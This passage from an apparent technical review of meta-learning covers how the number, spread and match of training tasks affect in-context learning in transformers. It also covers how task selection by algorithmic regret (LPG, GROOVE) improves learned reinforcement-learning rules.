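However, a shortage of data is unlikely to explain Raventós and colleagues' threshold. A list of 2¹⁵ tasks with 8 weights each contains about 262,000 numbers, and their main network trained on about 2 billion input–output pairs, or nearly 8,000 pairs per number. If Cagnetta and Christensen's count carries over to regression, an ideal learner would have known the list almost perfectly long before training ended. Something about the network or its training must have kept the network from doing the same. Possible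 causes include limited storage, the race that Gibson and colleagues describe, and the implicit regularisation that Raventós and colleagues suspected, which is a tendency of training to favour some solutions without an explicit penalty.

These accounts make different predictions for much longer training. If a hard storage limit is responsible, the network should keep its general solution however long it trains. If slow learning is responsible, the network should eventually lose that solution, and the threshold should rise as training gets longer. Gibson and colleagues' results suggest that both can happen, at different numbers of tasks.

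### A simpler model with an exact threshold

*Asymptotic Theory of In-Context Learning by Linear Attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) solves a simpler version of the regression problem exactly. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to training and test tasks from different distributions. Linear attention is a simplified transformer layer. It multiplies each input in the context by its output, averages the results, and applies a learned matrix to the average to estimate w. The matrix is essentially all it can learn.

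Suppose each task has d weights and training uses k different tasks. The learned matrix keeps the directions in which the training tasks vary and shrinks the others. If k is less than d, the task vectors span only k of the d directions, and the matrix sets the rest to zero. On a new task, the network then misses an average share of

$$1-\frac{k}{d}$$

of the signal, even with unlimited training sequences and unlimited examples in the context. At k = d the share reaches zero and stays there. With 8 weights, four training tasks would leave half the signal out of reach, and eight would leave out none.

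Raventós and colleagues' threshold for 8 weights is about 2,000 times higher. As Cagnetta and Christensen point out, linear attention cannot represent the memorising solution exactly, so the model has no switch from one solution to the other. Its transition marks the number of tasks that cover every direction. A full transformer that trains on eight tasks can cover every direction and still memorise all eight. (Even in the linear model, tasks beyond the first d do not always help, and they can do harm when they match the target tasks poorly.)

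### Number and spread

If diversity were measured only by M, the number of training tasks, a million regressions with nearly identical weights would count as very diverse. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore varied how widely the tasks were spread. Each task was a vector of 10 weights with length 1, which is a point on a sphere. The training tasks all came from a cap around one pole. A 15° cap contains only tasks within 15° of the pole, a 90° cap is half the sphere, and a 180° cap is the whole sphere. The researchers trained a transformer on each of 12 caps, drawing a new task from the cap for every sequence of 50 examples, and tested it on tasks at all distances from the pole.

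With caps smaller than about 120°, the transformers did well on new tasks inside the cap and much worse on tasks outside it. With larger caps, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. The optimal Bayesian estimator for a cap can't do this, because its estimate always stays within the cap. Adding noise to the outputs moved the transition to about 135°. Transitions also appeared when the task was classification or fitting a small nonlinear network.

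In 10 dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere, so the region these networks generalised to was only about 6% of it. Coverage alone does not determine the transition, which was still at around 120° in three dimensions, where a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere. The distance to the nearest training task may matter more, because it does not depend on the number of dimensions. With a 120° cap, a test task 175° from the pole is always 55° from the nearest possible training task. The number of layers made no difference to the transition either.

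Narrow training also helped when the context held only a few examples. In that case, transformers trained on tasks from a small cap beat ordinary least squares on new tasks from the same cap, because training had already narrowed the range of likely answers.

To study number and spread together, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, covering 12 cap sizes and lists of between 4 and 2,048 tasks. They counted a normalised error below 0.01 as success. The results fell into three regions:

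| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | New tasks near the opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Fails | Fails |
| Many, in a narrow cap | Succeeds | Fails |
| Many, in a wide cap | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Cap size and list length interact, because the boundary for success near the opposite pole ran diagonally across the chart of the two. Performance was poor with wide caps and short lists, even on new tasks from inside the cap. A wider cap spreads the same number of tasks more thinly, so widening the range of tasks without adding more of them can worsen performance.

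*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity in terms of low-dimensional subspaces, and likewise derives that a network can succeed on tasks that had zero probability in training. It also finds that diversity can speed up training, because the network first learns what the tasks have in common and then quickly learns how they differ. However, Goddard and colleagues cite work by Hill and colleagues (2025) in which transformers failed on weight vectors at right angles to all those in training. They suggest that such tasks have nothing in common with the training tasks, at least by the usual measure of similarity for linear problems.

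### What learning theory requires

Long before these experiments, Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, asked how many tasks a system needs in order to learn a bias that also suits new tasks. Baxter's learner chooses between hypothesis spaces, which are sets of possible solutions. For example, each set might contain all the classifiers that use one particular group of image features. The learner picks the set that contains good solutions to n training tasks, drawn at random from an "environment" of tasks. Baxter proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen set will be at most ε worse on average for new tasks from the same environment, provided that each task comes with enough examples and

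$$n\;\ge\;\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{8\,C}{\delta}$$

C is the capacity, which measures how many meaningfully different sets the learner can choose from. A more flexible learner needs more tasks, because it has more ways to find a bias that fits the training tasks by luck. (The full theorem also requires at least 64/ε² tasks, which matters less.)

The number of examples needed per task falls as the number of tasks rises. Baxter's bound for learning neural-network features grows like a + b/n, where n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples needed per task when the right features are already known, and b measures the complexity of the possible features. If a = 10 and b = 1,000, and ignoring constants, a single task would need about 1,010 examples, while 100 tasks would need about 20 each.

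Raventós and colleagues' experiment fits Baxter's framework closely. The environment is the normal distribution, and the M training tasks are a sample from it. Memorising the list is then overfitting to tasks instead of examples. On this view, it is less surprising that a worse fit to the training tasks gives better results on new ones, since in ordinary machine learning a model that fits noise in its training data also does worse on new data. Two of the experimental effects are also consistent with Baxter's bound. Weight decay, which restricts a network, lowered the threshold, and enlarging the small network raised it. But the theory doesn't explain why a network that can memorise the list would learn the general rule instead.

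Baxter's numbers are of little practical use. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 130,000 tasks even when the capacity takes its smallest possible value of 1. This is a worst-case guarantee, so far fewer tasks may be enough. It also covers only the average error on new tasks. If that average is 2%, up to a tenth of the tasks could still have an error of 20%. The new tasks must also come from the same environment as the training tasks, so the theorem does not cover tests like Goddard and colleagues', which use tasks from outside the cap.

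Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, replace random sampling of tasks with an explicit condition on their diversity. In their model, all tasks share a representation, which turns raw inputs into a few useful features, and each task combines these features in its own way. The learner estimates the representation from t training tasks with n examples each. It then keeps the representation fixed and fits a new task from m examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its excess error on the new task is at most

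$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal H)+t\,C(\mathcal F)}{nt}}\;+\;\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal F)}{m}}$$

C(H) is the complexity of the representation, C(F) is the complexity of the part specific to each task, and ν is the diversity of the training tasks. Tripuraneni and colleagues define the training tasks as diverse if any wrong representation that would cause a large error on some new task also causes a noticeable error on the training tasks. More precisely, for every wrong representation the learner might end up with, the worst error on a new task must be no more than 1/ν times the average error on the training tasks, plus a small allowance.

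If each task is a weighted sum of the features, this means the tasks' weight vectors must point in all directions of the feature space. Suppose there are two features and each task uses only one. If half the tasks use each feature, ν is proportional to 0.5. If 90% use the first feature, ν is proportional to 0.1, which makes the first term of the bound five times as large. The learner would need 25 times as many examples per task to offset this. If no task uses the second feature, ν is zero and no amount of data helps, because training never tests whether the learner has learned that feature correctly.

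A small number of well-chosen tasks can therefore be enough. With r features, r tasks can cover every direction, and more examples per task will then bring the first term as close to zero as needed. A low ν only increases the number of examples required. Tripuraneni and colleagues contrast this with an earlier general bound by Maurer and colleagues, in which only more tasks could reduce the error from learning the representation. Their own result assumes that the inputs have the same distribution in every task and that the learner's model can express the true representation.

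This condition is still too weak for a transformer that learns in context. Half of Goddard and colleagues' sphere covers all directions as evenly as the whole sphere, because reversing a weight vector's sign doesn't change its contribution to each direction. ν, as measured for linear tasks, is therefore the same for both, yet the transformers did well on the whole sphere only once their training tasks covered a cap of about 120°. In Tripuraneni and colleagues' model, only the representation carries over from training, and a fixed method then fits each new task without favouring any part of the sphere. A transformer also learns the fitting method, so if all its training tasks come from one half of the sphere, it can learn a method that favours answers in that half.

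## Match between training tasks and target tasks

A fitting method that favours one half of the sphere does no harm if every target task lies in that half. The quality of a training distribution therefore depends on the target tasks, which no measure of diversity accounts for.

### How a distribution can be unrepresentative

Let p(T) be the frequency of a task in meta-training and q(T) its frequency among the target tasks. Meta-training minimises the average loss under p, but users experience the average under q. As long as training includes every target task, the two are related by

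$$\sum_T q(T)\,\mathcal L_T=\sum_T p(T)\,\frac{q(T)}{p(T)}\,\mathcal L_T$$

The ratio q(T)/p(T) is the factor by which each training task's weight should have been multiplied. A ratio of 5 means a task comes up five times as often in use as it did in training. A training distribution is representative if the ratio is 1 for every task. If p(T) is zero for some target task, the ratio is infinite, and reweighting the training tasks cannot correct the mismatch.

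Strictly speaking, a training distribution can fail to match the target tasks only by omitting some of them or by giving tasks the wrong weights. Two special cases are easy to overlook. The training tasks may be of the right kind but the wrong size or length, or they may lack a structure that the target tasks share.

Nam, Sun and colleagues tested the effect of leaving tasks out of meta-training in *Skill-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their agent starts in the middle of a simulated maze and gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, so each goal location is a task. They meta-trained it on ten goals in the top quarter of the maze. It then learned new goals in the top quarter faster than a comparison agent that had the same library of basic movements but no meta-training. It did slightly worse than the comparison agent on goals in the bottom quarter. The harm may have been small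 because the library came from movements recorded all over the maze.

Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026) ran an unusually clean experiment on the effect of giving training tasks the wrong weights, in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*. Each task is to tell whether a five-second recording contains a faint simulated earthquake or only noise. The researchers produced 243 tasks by varying five settings of the simulator, reserved 102 for testing, and compared two ways of sampling from the rest. In uniform sampling, every task had the same chance of being chosen. In "diverse" sampling, they arranged the tasks in a tree by similarity and gave each branch the same weight, so that a cluster of near-duplicates could not dominate.

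Diverse sampling lowered accuracy on the simulated test tasks because it shifted weight towards training tasks that resembled them less. It raised accuracy on 35 other test tasks, made from real earthquake recordings, where it shifted weight towards more similar training tasks. Similarity to the test tasks predicted the direction of both results, while diversity predicted only one. However, this evidence comes from only two sampling rules and two test collections. The similarity measure was also imperfect, because the models adapted to the real recordings more slowly than expected from their moderate measured similarity to the simulated ones.

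*Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of training tasks at the wrong scale. The researchers meta-trained an ant robot to run at given speeds, using a range of either 0 to 3 or 0 to 5. The two ranges led to very different performance, and the researchers call the wider one miscalibrated. Mismatches in scale or duration can also be harmless. Goddard and colleagues trained transformers on weight vectors of length 1, and those trained on spherical caps of at least about 45° also handled shorter vectors. Mikulik and colleagues' LSTMs still worked on sequences longer than those in training.

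Missing structure is harder to detect, because no single task reveals it. *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020) compares reinforcement-learning tasks generated by a grammar, a set of rules that combine simple parts into larger patterns, with "null" tasks that have the same statistical complexity but lack those rules. People did better on the structured tasks, while a meta-trained network did better on the null tasks. So a designer who matches the statistics of the target tasks may still leave out the rules behind them, and even when the rules are present, a network may not exploit them as people do.

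Training tasks can also share a pattern that the target tasks lack. Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski (2026), in *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings*, give the example of type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which have overlapping symptoms but different mechanisms. In their simulations, a meta-learner that grouped tasks by correlations did best on target tasks close to its training tasks but lost this advantage on more distant ones. A meta-learner that used a single prior for all tasks became worse than a model trained on the target task alone, and this *negative transfer* grew with distance.

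The effect was much milder on real medical records. Mäkinen and colleagues tested three standard meta-learners on diseases absent from training, and the meta-learners generally beat a model trained only on the target disease. The exception was heart attacks, where the meta-learners scored 0.695 to 0.701 and the single-disease model scored 0.704. These gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it.

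### An exact account of wrong weights

Letey and colleagues calculate how much a mismatch between training and target tasks worsens performance in the linear-attention model, the simplified transformer layer that estimates a task's d weights by applying one learned matrix. Training tasks come from a normal distribution with covariance matrix C<sub>train</sub>, and target tasks come from one with covariance matrix C<sub>test</sub>. A covariance matrix describes how much the weights vary in each direction. If it is diagonal, its nonzero entries are the variances of the individual weights.

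For large d, the error on target tasks splits into two terms:

$$e \;\simeq\; e_{\text{general}}\;+\;\frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\,K\big)$$

The general term depends on how much the target tasks vary in total, but not on the directions in which they vary. The second term, the misalignment error, contains a matrix K that depends on the training distribution, the number of training tasks and sequences, the context length and the noise. K is larger in directions where the training tasks varied less, so variation among the target tasks adds the most error there. Letey and colleagues prove this inverse ordering when there are more than d² training sequences and conjecture that it always holds.

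A simple proxy for the misalignment error replaces K with the inverse of C<sub>train</sub>:

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\,C_{\text{train}}^{-1}\big)$$

Suppose there are two weights and C<sub>train</sub> = diag(1.8, 0.2), so the first weight has nine times the variance of the second. The inverse is diag(0.56, 5). If the target tasks have the same covariance, the proxy is (1.8 × 0.56 + 0.2 × 5)/2 = 1. With the same total variance of 2, the proxy is 0.56 if only the first weight varies across the target tasks and 5 if only the second does.

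The proxy leaves out the number of examples in the context. With unlimited training data, the full formula becomes simple enough to include it. If the training variance in some direction is c, then the entry of K for that direction is

$$\Big(\frac{\sigma}{c+\sigma}\Big)^2,\qquad \sigma=\frac{\text{label noise}+\text{average training variance}}{\text{examples per weight}}$$

This comes from shrinkage. An estimate from a few examples is noisy, so the trained network multiplies it by c/(c + σ) and loses the rest of the signal. This factor is close to 1 in strong directions and close to 0 in weak ones. In the table, labels have no noise, each diagonal entry stands for half of a large number of weights, and the target tasks' signal has a variance of 1.

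| Target tasks vary in | Proxy | Misalignment error, 2 examples per weight | Same, 20 examples per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong directions only | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Both, as in training | 1 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| The weak directions only | 5 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

A network tested only in the weak directions loses half of the signal with two examples per weight, but only 4% with 20. Extra examples can therefore make up for low weight in training, as they did for the coin predictors.

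A longer context cannot make up for a direction that is missing from the training tasks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* derives the error for target tasks at an angle θ to the space that the training tasks span. At any context length, a fraction sin²θ of the signal cannot be recovered, which is a quarter at 30° and all of it at 90°. A small GPT-2-style transformer showed the same pattern. But a transformer can fail even on target tasks inside the span, as Goddard and colleagues' experiments with narrow caps showed.

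### Why more tasks, or a perfect copy, can be worse

In the solvable model, the error falls steadily with the number of training tasks when those tasks are well aligned with the target tasks. When they are poorly aligned, adding training tasks can make the error fall and then rise, or rise throughout.

Training on more tasks can increase error on the target tasks because it teaches the network to use directions that it would otherwise ignore. Each of these directions adds estimation noise from the limited context, but it adds useful signal only if the target tasks vary along it. Suppose the training tasks have a variance of 1.98 in half the directions and 0.02 in the other half, while the target tasks vary only in the low-variance half. With two examples per weight, a network trained on unlimited tasks has an error of about 1.08, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

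Letey and colleagues also asked which training distribution is best for a given target distribution. They considered distributions in which the variance falls off from one direction to the next according to a power law. When there were few training tasks, a distribution with a steeper fall-off than the target's gave a lower error than the target distribution itself. A system can learn only a few directions well from a small number of tasks, so it helps to concentrate training on the directions in which the target tasks vary most. If the fall-off is too steep, the error rises again because the training tasks vary too little in the other directions. The advantage of a steeper fall-off also shrinks as the number of training tasks grows.

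This is weaker evidence against matching than it may seem, because the better training distribution still ranks the directions in the same order as the target distribution and only exaggerates the differences. The result also comes from the formula alone, and Letey and colleagues did not test it on a nonlinear transformer.

They tested whether misalignment predicts error by training a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention on regressions with 20 weights, then measuring its error on many target distributions. Ranking the distributions by the misalignment term gave almost the same order as ranking them by error, with a rank correlation of 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement). The simple proxy reached 0.96, and the inverse of centred kernel alignment, a standard similarity measure, reached only 0.39. So the measure still predicts error after a change of architecture, at least for linear regression.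 The experiment varied the target distribution and kept the training covariance fixed, whereas a designer has to choose the training distribution for a given target.

### Preparing for distant targets

A designer who does not know what the target tasks will be can use a heavy-tailed training distribution, in which extreme tasks are uncommon but not extremely rare. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, find that this makes a system more robust to tasks far from most of the training tasks, but requires more training tasks.

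The benefit follows from a theorem about how quickly an ideal Bayesian predictor settles on the right task. Let π(θ*) be the density of the training distribution at the true task θ*, and let T be the number of observations in the context. Under mild conditions,

$$\mathbb E\big[D_\rho(\theta\,\|\,\theta^*)\big]\;\le\;\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)}\;+\;O\!\Big(\frac{\log T}{T}\Big)$$

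The Rényi divergence D<sub>ρ</sub>, with ρ fixed between 0 and 1, measures how different the data from two tasks look, per observation. The left side averages this divergence over the tasks that remain plausible after T observations. The bound resembles the earlier limit of log 1/P(θ*) on total excess loss, but it applies to the predictor's final state, which matters more to someone who reads only the last answer.

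The shape of the tails of π determines how fast log 1/π(θ*) grows as θ* moves away from the centre. Suppose each task has a single parameter, and π is either a normal distribution or a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve with much heavier tails. Both have a standard deviation of 1. For a task two standard deviations from the centre, the logarithm is 2.9 under the normal distribution and 3.7 under the Student-t. At ten standard deviations, the values are 50.9 and 9.7. The normal distribution is slightly better for the nearer task, but for the farther one, reducing the leading term of the bound to the same value takes about five times as many observations under the normal distribution as under the Student-t.

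Heavy-tailed task distributions have a drawback when the number of training tasks is limited. Azizian and Hasan bound the gap between the loss on N training tasks and the loss on new tasks from the same distribution. The bound shrinks like 1/√N, but it is larger for heavy-tailed distributions because a few extreme tasks can distort the sample. For a bound that holds with 99% probability, one factor is 10 for a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and 1.7 for one with ten. If everything else in the bound were equal, the heavier-tailed distribution would need about 36 times as many tasks to reach the same bound.

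Azizian and Hasan's experiments with transformers trained on linear regression were consistent with this. They gave all the training distributions the same variance and moved the target tasks progressively further from the centre. With unlimited training tasks, light-tailed training distributions gave better results for small shifts, and heavy-tailed ones gave better results for large shifts. With few training tasks, heavy-tailed distributions lost their advantage at large shifts. The result for unlimited training tasks also held for a simple random process that keeps returning to its mean.

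The number of tasks needed also depends on the data within each task. In an experiment on random processes with long memory, cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when the dependence on past values was strong, but hardly changed it when the dependence was weak.

Azizian and Hasan suggest that the trade-off applies directly to tabular models and may extend to language models, but they tested only such numerical problems. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review that includes this work, also cautions that the evidence comes from narrower settings than in-context learning in general.

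### Distributions that are too wide or too narrow

*Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* reports a simple case in which training on the whole region known to contain the possible targets was the worst choice, even though it seems like the safe one. An agent has to move a point to a goal on a plane, and it gets one gradient step to adapt to each new goal. The researchers meta-trained it with MAML on goals from square boxes of different sizes, using five random seeds per box, and tested it on a grid of goals with coordinates between −2 and 2.

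| Range of training coordinates | Seeds that converged |
|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 3 of 5 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 (the usual benchmark) | 5 of 5 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 of 5 |
| −2 to 2 (the whole test region) | 1 of 5 |

The largest box matched the test region exactly, but four of its five runs failed. The usual box covers only a sixteenth of that region but generalised reasonably well. Setting p = q is therefore of little use if the learner can't be trained on that distribution. The researchers describe this as underfitting, where the tasks are too varied for the agent to specialise to any of them. When the tasks are too similar, the agent adapts poorly even to tasks just outside the training range.

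The algorithm's settings are a possible confound. The researchers took them from the original MAML experiments, which used the −0.5 to 0.5 box, and changed only the tasks. With a smaller step size or longer training, more runs might have succeeded on the wider boxes. With five seeds, the difference between two and three successes means little, though the difference between five and one is harder to dismiss.

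The size of the training box made no visible difference when the researchers replaced the point with a simulated ant robot, which is harder to control. They suspect that extra components in the ant's reward, such as a bonus for survival and a penalty for large movements, stabilised training. In the running task, the difficulty of a target speed mattered more than whether it fell within the training range. The ant did better at speeds near zero, even those outside its training range, than at high speeds inside it, because a target speed of zero only requires standing still. A poor result on a target task therefore doesn't prove that the training tasks left it out.

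### Does diversity matter for its own sake?

On one view, diverse training tasks are useful only because some of them may resemble the target tasks. A designer who doesn't know the target tasks should therefore spread the training tasks widely, but one who knows them should train on them directly. The ideal Bayesian predictor fits this view, because other tasks in its training distribution only take weight from the target task. The earthquake experiments fit it too, since sampling for diversity helped when it also increased similarity to the target tasks and hurt when it didn't. Heavy-tailed training distributions also help with distant targets because they give those targets more weight.

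The match between training and target tasks does not fully explain how well real networks solve new tasks. Raventós and colleagues' networks needed a long list of training tasks to solve new ones, even though both came from the same distribution. A longer list may have helped because it matched that distribution better, but this does not explain why networks trained on more than a threshold number of tasks solved new ones better than the optimal strategy for their list would have.

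The sphere experiments are harder to explain by how well the training tasks match the target tasks. When Goddard and colleagues widened the cap of training tasks from 90° to 120°, error fell greatly on targets near the opposite pole, even though the training tasks still did not overlap with those targets. The wider cap did bring the nearest training tasks closer to those targets, but if closeness explained the improvement, training on the whole sphere should have worked much better still, and it worked only about as well as the 120° cap.

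Diverse training tasks therefore make it more likely that training includes something like the target, and they can lead a network to learn a general method instead of a specialised one. A general method is useful even when the designer knows the target tasks, if only a few of them are available for training. Its disadvantage is that it needs more examples in the context than a specialised method does when the training tasks match the target well. The evidence that diversity leads to general methods comes mainly from small regression and classification problems, where a single method can solve every task. It is much less clear that a general method exists for tasks as different as those given to a robot or a language model.

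Designers who want to rely on the match between training and target tasks also need a way to measure it. Myren and colleagues calculated similarity using models they had trained on the test tasks, and Letey and colleagues' formula requires the covariance of the target tasks. Without that information, designers cannot tell in advance whether reweighting the training tasks for diversity will help or hurt.

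## Informative tasks: evidence from learned reinforcement-learning rules

Researchers can meta-train a reinforcement-learning rule on tiny mazes and then use it to train agents on Atari games. Some mazes are much better training tasks than others, even though all of them are about equally unlike Atari games in how they look and play. They differ in *informativeness*, which is how much training on a task improves performance on other tasks.

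Let J(S) be the average score that a rule reaches on the target tasks after meta-training on the set S. The informativeness of an extra task T is then

$$I(T\mid S)=J(S\cup\{T\})-J(S)$$

The value depends on S, because a second copy of a maze adds little, however useful the first was. A task can match the targets perfectly and still be uninformative if the rule already gets the best achievable result on it. A diverse set can also be uninformative. If solid walls surround the goal in every one of a thousand different mazes, all rules score zero and the outer loop cannot use the scores to choose between them.

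Measuring I(T | S) directly is impractical for more than a few tasks, because every candidate needs its own meta-training run. The fastest implementation discussed below takes three hours per run on one graphics processor, so testing 10,000 candidate mazes one at a time would take 30,000 hours, without repeats to average out noise. Researchers therefore compare whole sets of tasks, or look for a measure that predicts informativeness and takes less computation.

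### Number and content in Learned Policy Gradient

In 2020, Oh and colleagues introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), a rule for training reinforcement-learning agents. They meta-trained it only on toy environments, mostly small grids in which an agent collects objects, and then used it to train agents on Atari games. LPG did worse on Atari overall than A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard hand-designed algorithm, but it beat A2C on the toy environments and on a few Atari games. Oh and colleagues concluded that LPG specialises in certain kinds of problem rather than being worse in general.

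At each step, the LPG rule receives the reward, a flag for the end of the episode, the discount factor (how much less a later reward counts), the probability that the agent gave to its chosen action, and the agent's predictions for the current and next states. It never receives the picture on the screen or the agent's position in the maze. A maze in which reward comes long after the decisive move can therefore give LPG much the same inputs as an Atari game with the same delay. This is probably why LPG can learn anything about Atari from toy tasks, so a designer should compare tasks by the learning problems they pose and not by their appearance.

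Oh and colleagues tried three sets of training environments. Performance on Atari improved quickly as the sets grew. Certain environments helped a lot, especially "delayed chain" problems, in which the reward for a choice comes after a delay. They suggested that a general-purpose algorithm might be feasible once a larger set of environments was available.

Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, pointed out that the three task sets behind this evidence differed in both the number and the kinds of tasks. Either difference could explain the better transfer, and three data points are too few to separate their effects.

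### Five handmade levels against 64 random ones

Jackson and colleagues separated the two by drawing all their training tasks from one generator. It produces grid-worlds, which they call levels, that differ in size, walls, starting position, episode length and number of objects. Each object has its own reward, a probability of ending the episode when the agent collects it, and a probability of reappearing.

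LPG was meta-trained on random sets of up to 1,024 levels and tested on four games from Min-Atar, a simplified version of Atari. Every set came from the same generator, so the larger sets had more levels but not better ones on average. The overall score rose with the number of levels. This correlation was statistically significant overall and on three of the four games individually, and weakly positive on the fourth. The number of levels therefore matters even when their typical content stays the same.

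To vary content, they used five levels that Oh and colleagues had designed by hand to emphasize randomness and credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action earned a reward. One level is a 13 × 13 grid with one good object and one bad one. An episode ends when the agent collects either object or after 50 steps. Another level is a 9 × 9 grid with two good objects and five bad ones, and its episodes last up to 2,000 steps.

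These five levels gave a better rule than 64 random ones and, on Asterix, one of the four games, a better rule than 1,024 random ones. If the result depended only on how many informative levels a set contains, fewer than one random level in 13 would be as useful as a handmade one. This estimate is crude, but it fits Jackson and colleagues' report that few levels from their generator require much exploration because, for example, randomly placed walls rarely form a real maze.

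The experiment shows that the content of the levels matters, but not which aspects of it, because the handmade levels differ from random ones in several ways and nobody removed these differences one at a time. Five levels from one team are also a small sample of what a careful designer can do.

### Algorithmic regret

Designing levels by hand takes expertise, and the designer has to guess what the rule needs to practise. Jackson and colleagues wanted an automatic measure of how informative a level is. They started from regret, which here is the gap between the rule's performance on a level and that of the best possible learning rule for that level. High regret means a better rule would do much better on the level, so the current rule has something to learn from it.

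Nobody knows the best possible rule for each level, so they replaced it with a standard algorithm. *Algorithmic regret* is the final score of an agent trained by that algorithm minus the final score of an agent trained by the learned rule:

$$\text{AR}(\phi)=V_\phi(\text{A2C})-V_\phi(\eta)$$

Here φ is the level, η is the current learned rule, and V is the trained agent's expected score at the end of its lifetime, meaning the period it is given to learn.

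Jackson and colleagues note that LPG's update is flexible enough to represent A2C. The best rule LPG could learn for a level must therefore do at least as well as A2C, so algorithmic regret never exceeds true regret. If algorithmic regret is 0.5 on some level, the rule can improve there by at least 0.5.

They first tested the measure with a fixed set of training levels. They trained one copy of LPG to convergence, ranked 10,000 new levels by algorithmic regret, and meta-trained a fresh copy on the highest-ranked levels. At every training-set size, this gave a higher overall score on Min-Atar than training on the same number of random levels. With five levels, it also gave a higher overall score than training on the handmade levels.

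The advantage of selected levels shrank as the sets grew. Above 64 levels, selected and random levels each did better on two of the four games. Jackson and colleagues had expected some narrowing, because a larger set includes lower-ranked levels, which reduces its average regret. Random sampling also has more chances to find useful levels as the set grows. Selection therefore helps most when a designer can use only a few tasks, or has a generator that rarely produces good ones.

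### Why a perfect player chose worse levels

Jackson and colleagues tried measuring regret against a perfect player, whose score can be calculated exactly in a grid-world, instead of against A2C. Rules trained on the resulting levels did significantly worse on all four Min-Atar games, even though A2C often falls short of perfect play.

The reason becomes clearer if we split the gap between the perfect player's score V* and the current rule's score into two parts, where η* is the best possible rule for the level:

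$$V^*_\phi-V_\phi(\eta)=\underbrace{\big[V^*_\phi-V_\phi(\eta^*)\big]}_{\text{no rule can close}}+\underbrace{\big[V_\phi(\eta^*)-V_\phi(\eta)\big]}_{\text{true regret}}$$

A perfect player knows the level from the start, while a learning agent has to find the goal within its lifetime. The first bracket is the loss from not knowing the level in advance. It is largest on levels that are solvable in principle but too hard for any agent to learn in the time allowed, so these levels rank highest even though training on them does not improve the rule. The following scores are invented to show the effect.

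| Level | Learned rule | A2C | Perfect player | Algorithmic regret | Regret against perfect player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal beside the start | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Goal behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward comes late | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Maze too large to explore | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Algorithmic regret favors the level with a late reward, where A2C's success shows that an agent can learn, whereas regret measured against a perfect player ranks the unlearnable maze highest.

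Jackson and colleagues offer much the same explanation as a hypothesis, and they tested it by trying different comparison agents. On every game, A2C and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, another standard algorithm) both gave better results than a perfect player or a random one, and A2C gave better results than PPO. The researchers give two reasons for A2C's advantage over PPO. PPO did worse than A2C on grid-worlds, particularly hard ones, so it was less able to find difficult but learnable levels. LPG also cannot represent PPO, so PPO may succeed on levels where LPG never could.

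However, because algorithmic regret is measured against A2C, it is zero or negative on any level where A2C fails, even if LPG could have learned to solve that level. The measure is therefore good at finding levels where a learned rule lags behind an existing algorithm, but much less good at finding levels where it could surpass one. This limitation would matter more for a stronger rule than LPG, one that already beats A2C on nearly every level.

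### GROOVE

The full method, GROOVE, updates its choice of levels as the rule improves. It keeps a buffer of up to 4,000 levels with high algorithmic regret. When an agent's lifetime ends, GROOVE scores the level and starts a new agent, half the time on a level from the buffer and otherwise on a new random one. The method applies minimax regret, the principle of minimising the largest regret over a set of tasks. Scoring each level also requires training a second agent with A2C.

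Jackson and colleagues compared GROOVE with ordinary LPG, which uses the same kind of network but trains on random levels. Both trained only on grid-worlds. GROOVE had the higher average score on 39 Atari games and LPG on 17, with a tie on Montezuma's Revenge. On unseen grid-worlds, the two did about equally well on the easier half of their levels, but LPG scored below 75% of A2C's score on nearly three times as many levels as GROOVE. Selecting the training levels thus mostly improved the learned rule on levels where it had done poorly.

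Not every way of choosing levels helped. Earlier work on training single agents had selected levels by value loss, roughly how wrong the agent's predictions of its future reward are. On Min-Atar, the two versions that Jackson and colleagues tried were significantly better than random selection on only one of four games, and one of them was worse than random on the other three. Value loss may help identify useful levels for training an agent, but it is evidently a poor guide to which levels improve a learning rule.

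GROOVE did not close the gap to the best hand-designed algorithms on Atari. Its advantage over LPG was small on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. The researchers tested four Procgen games that A2C could learn. GROOVE did better on two, LPG did better on one, and they tied on the other. The researchers caution that their conclusions may not carry over to richer training environments, because it was only feasible to train on fast, simple grid-worlds.

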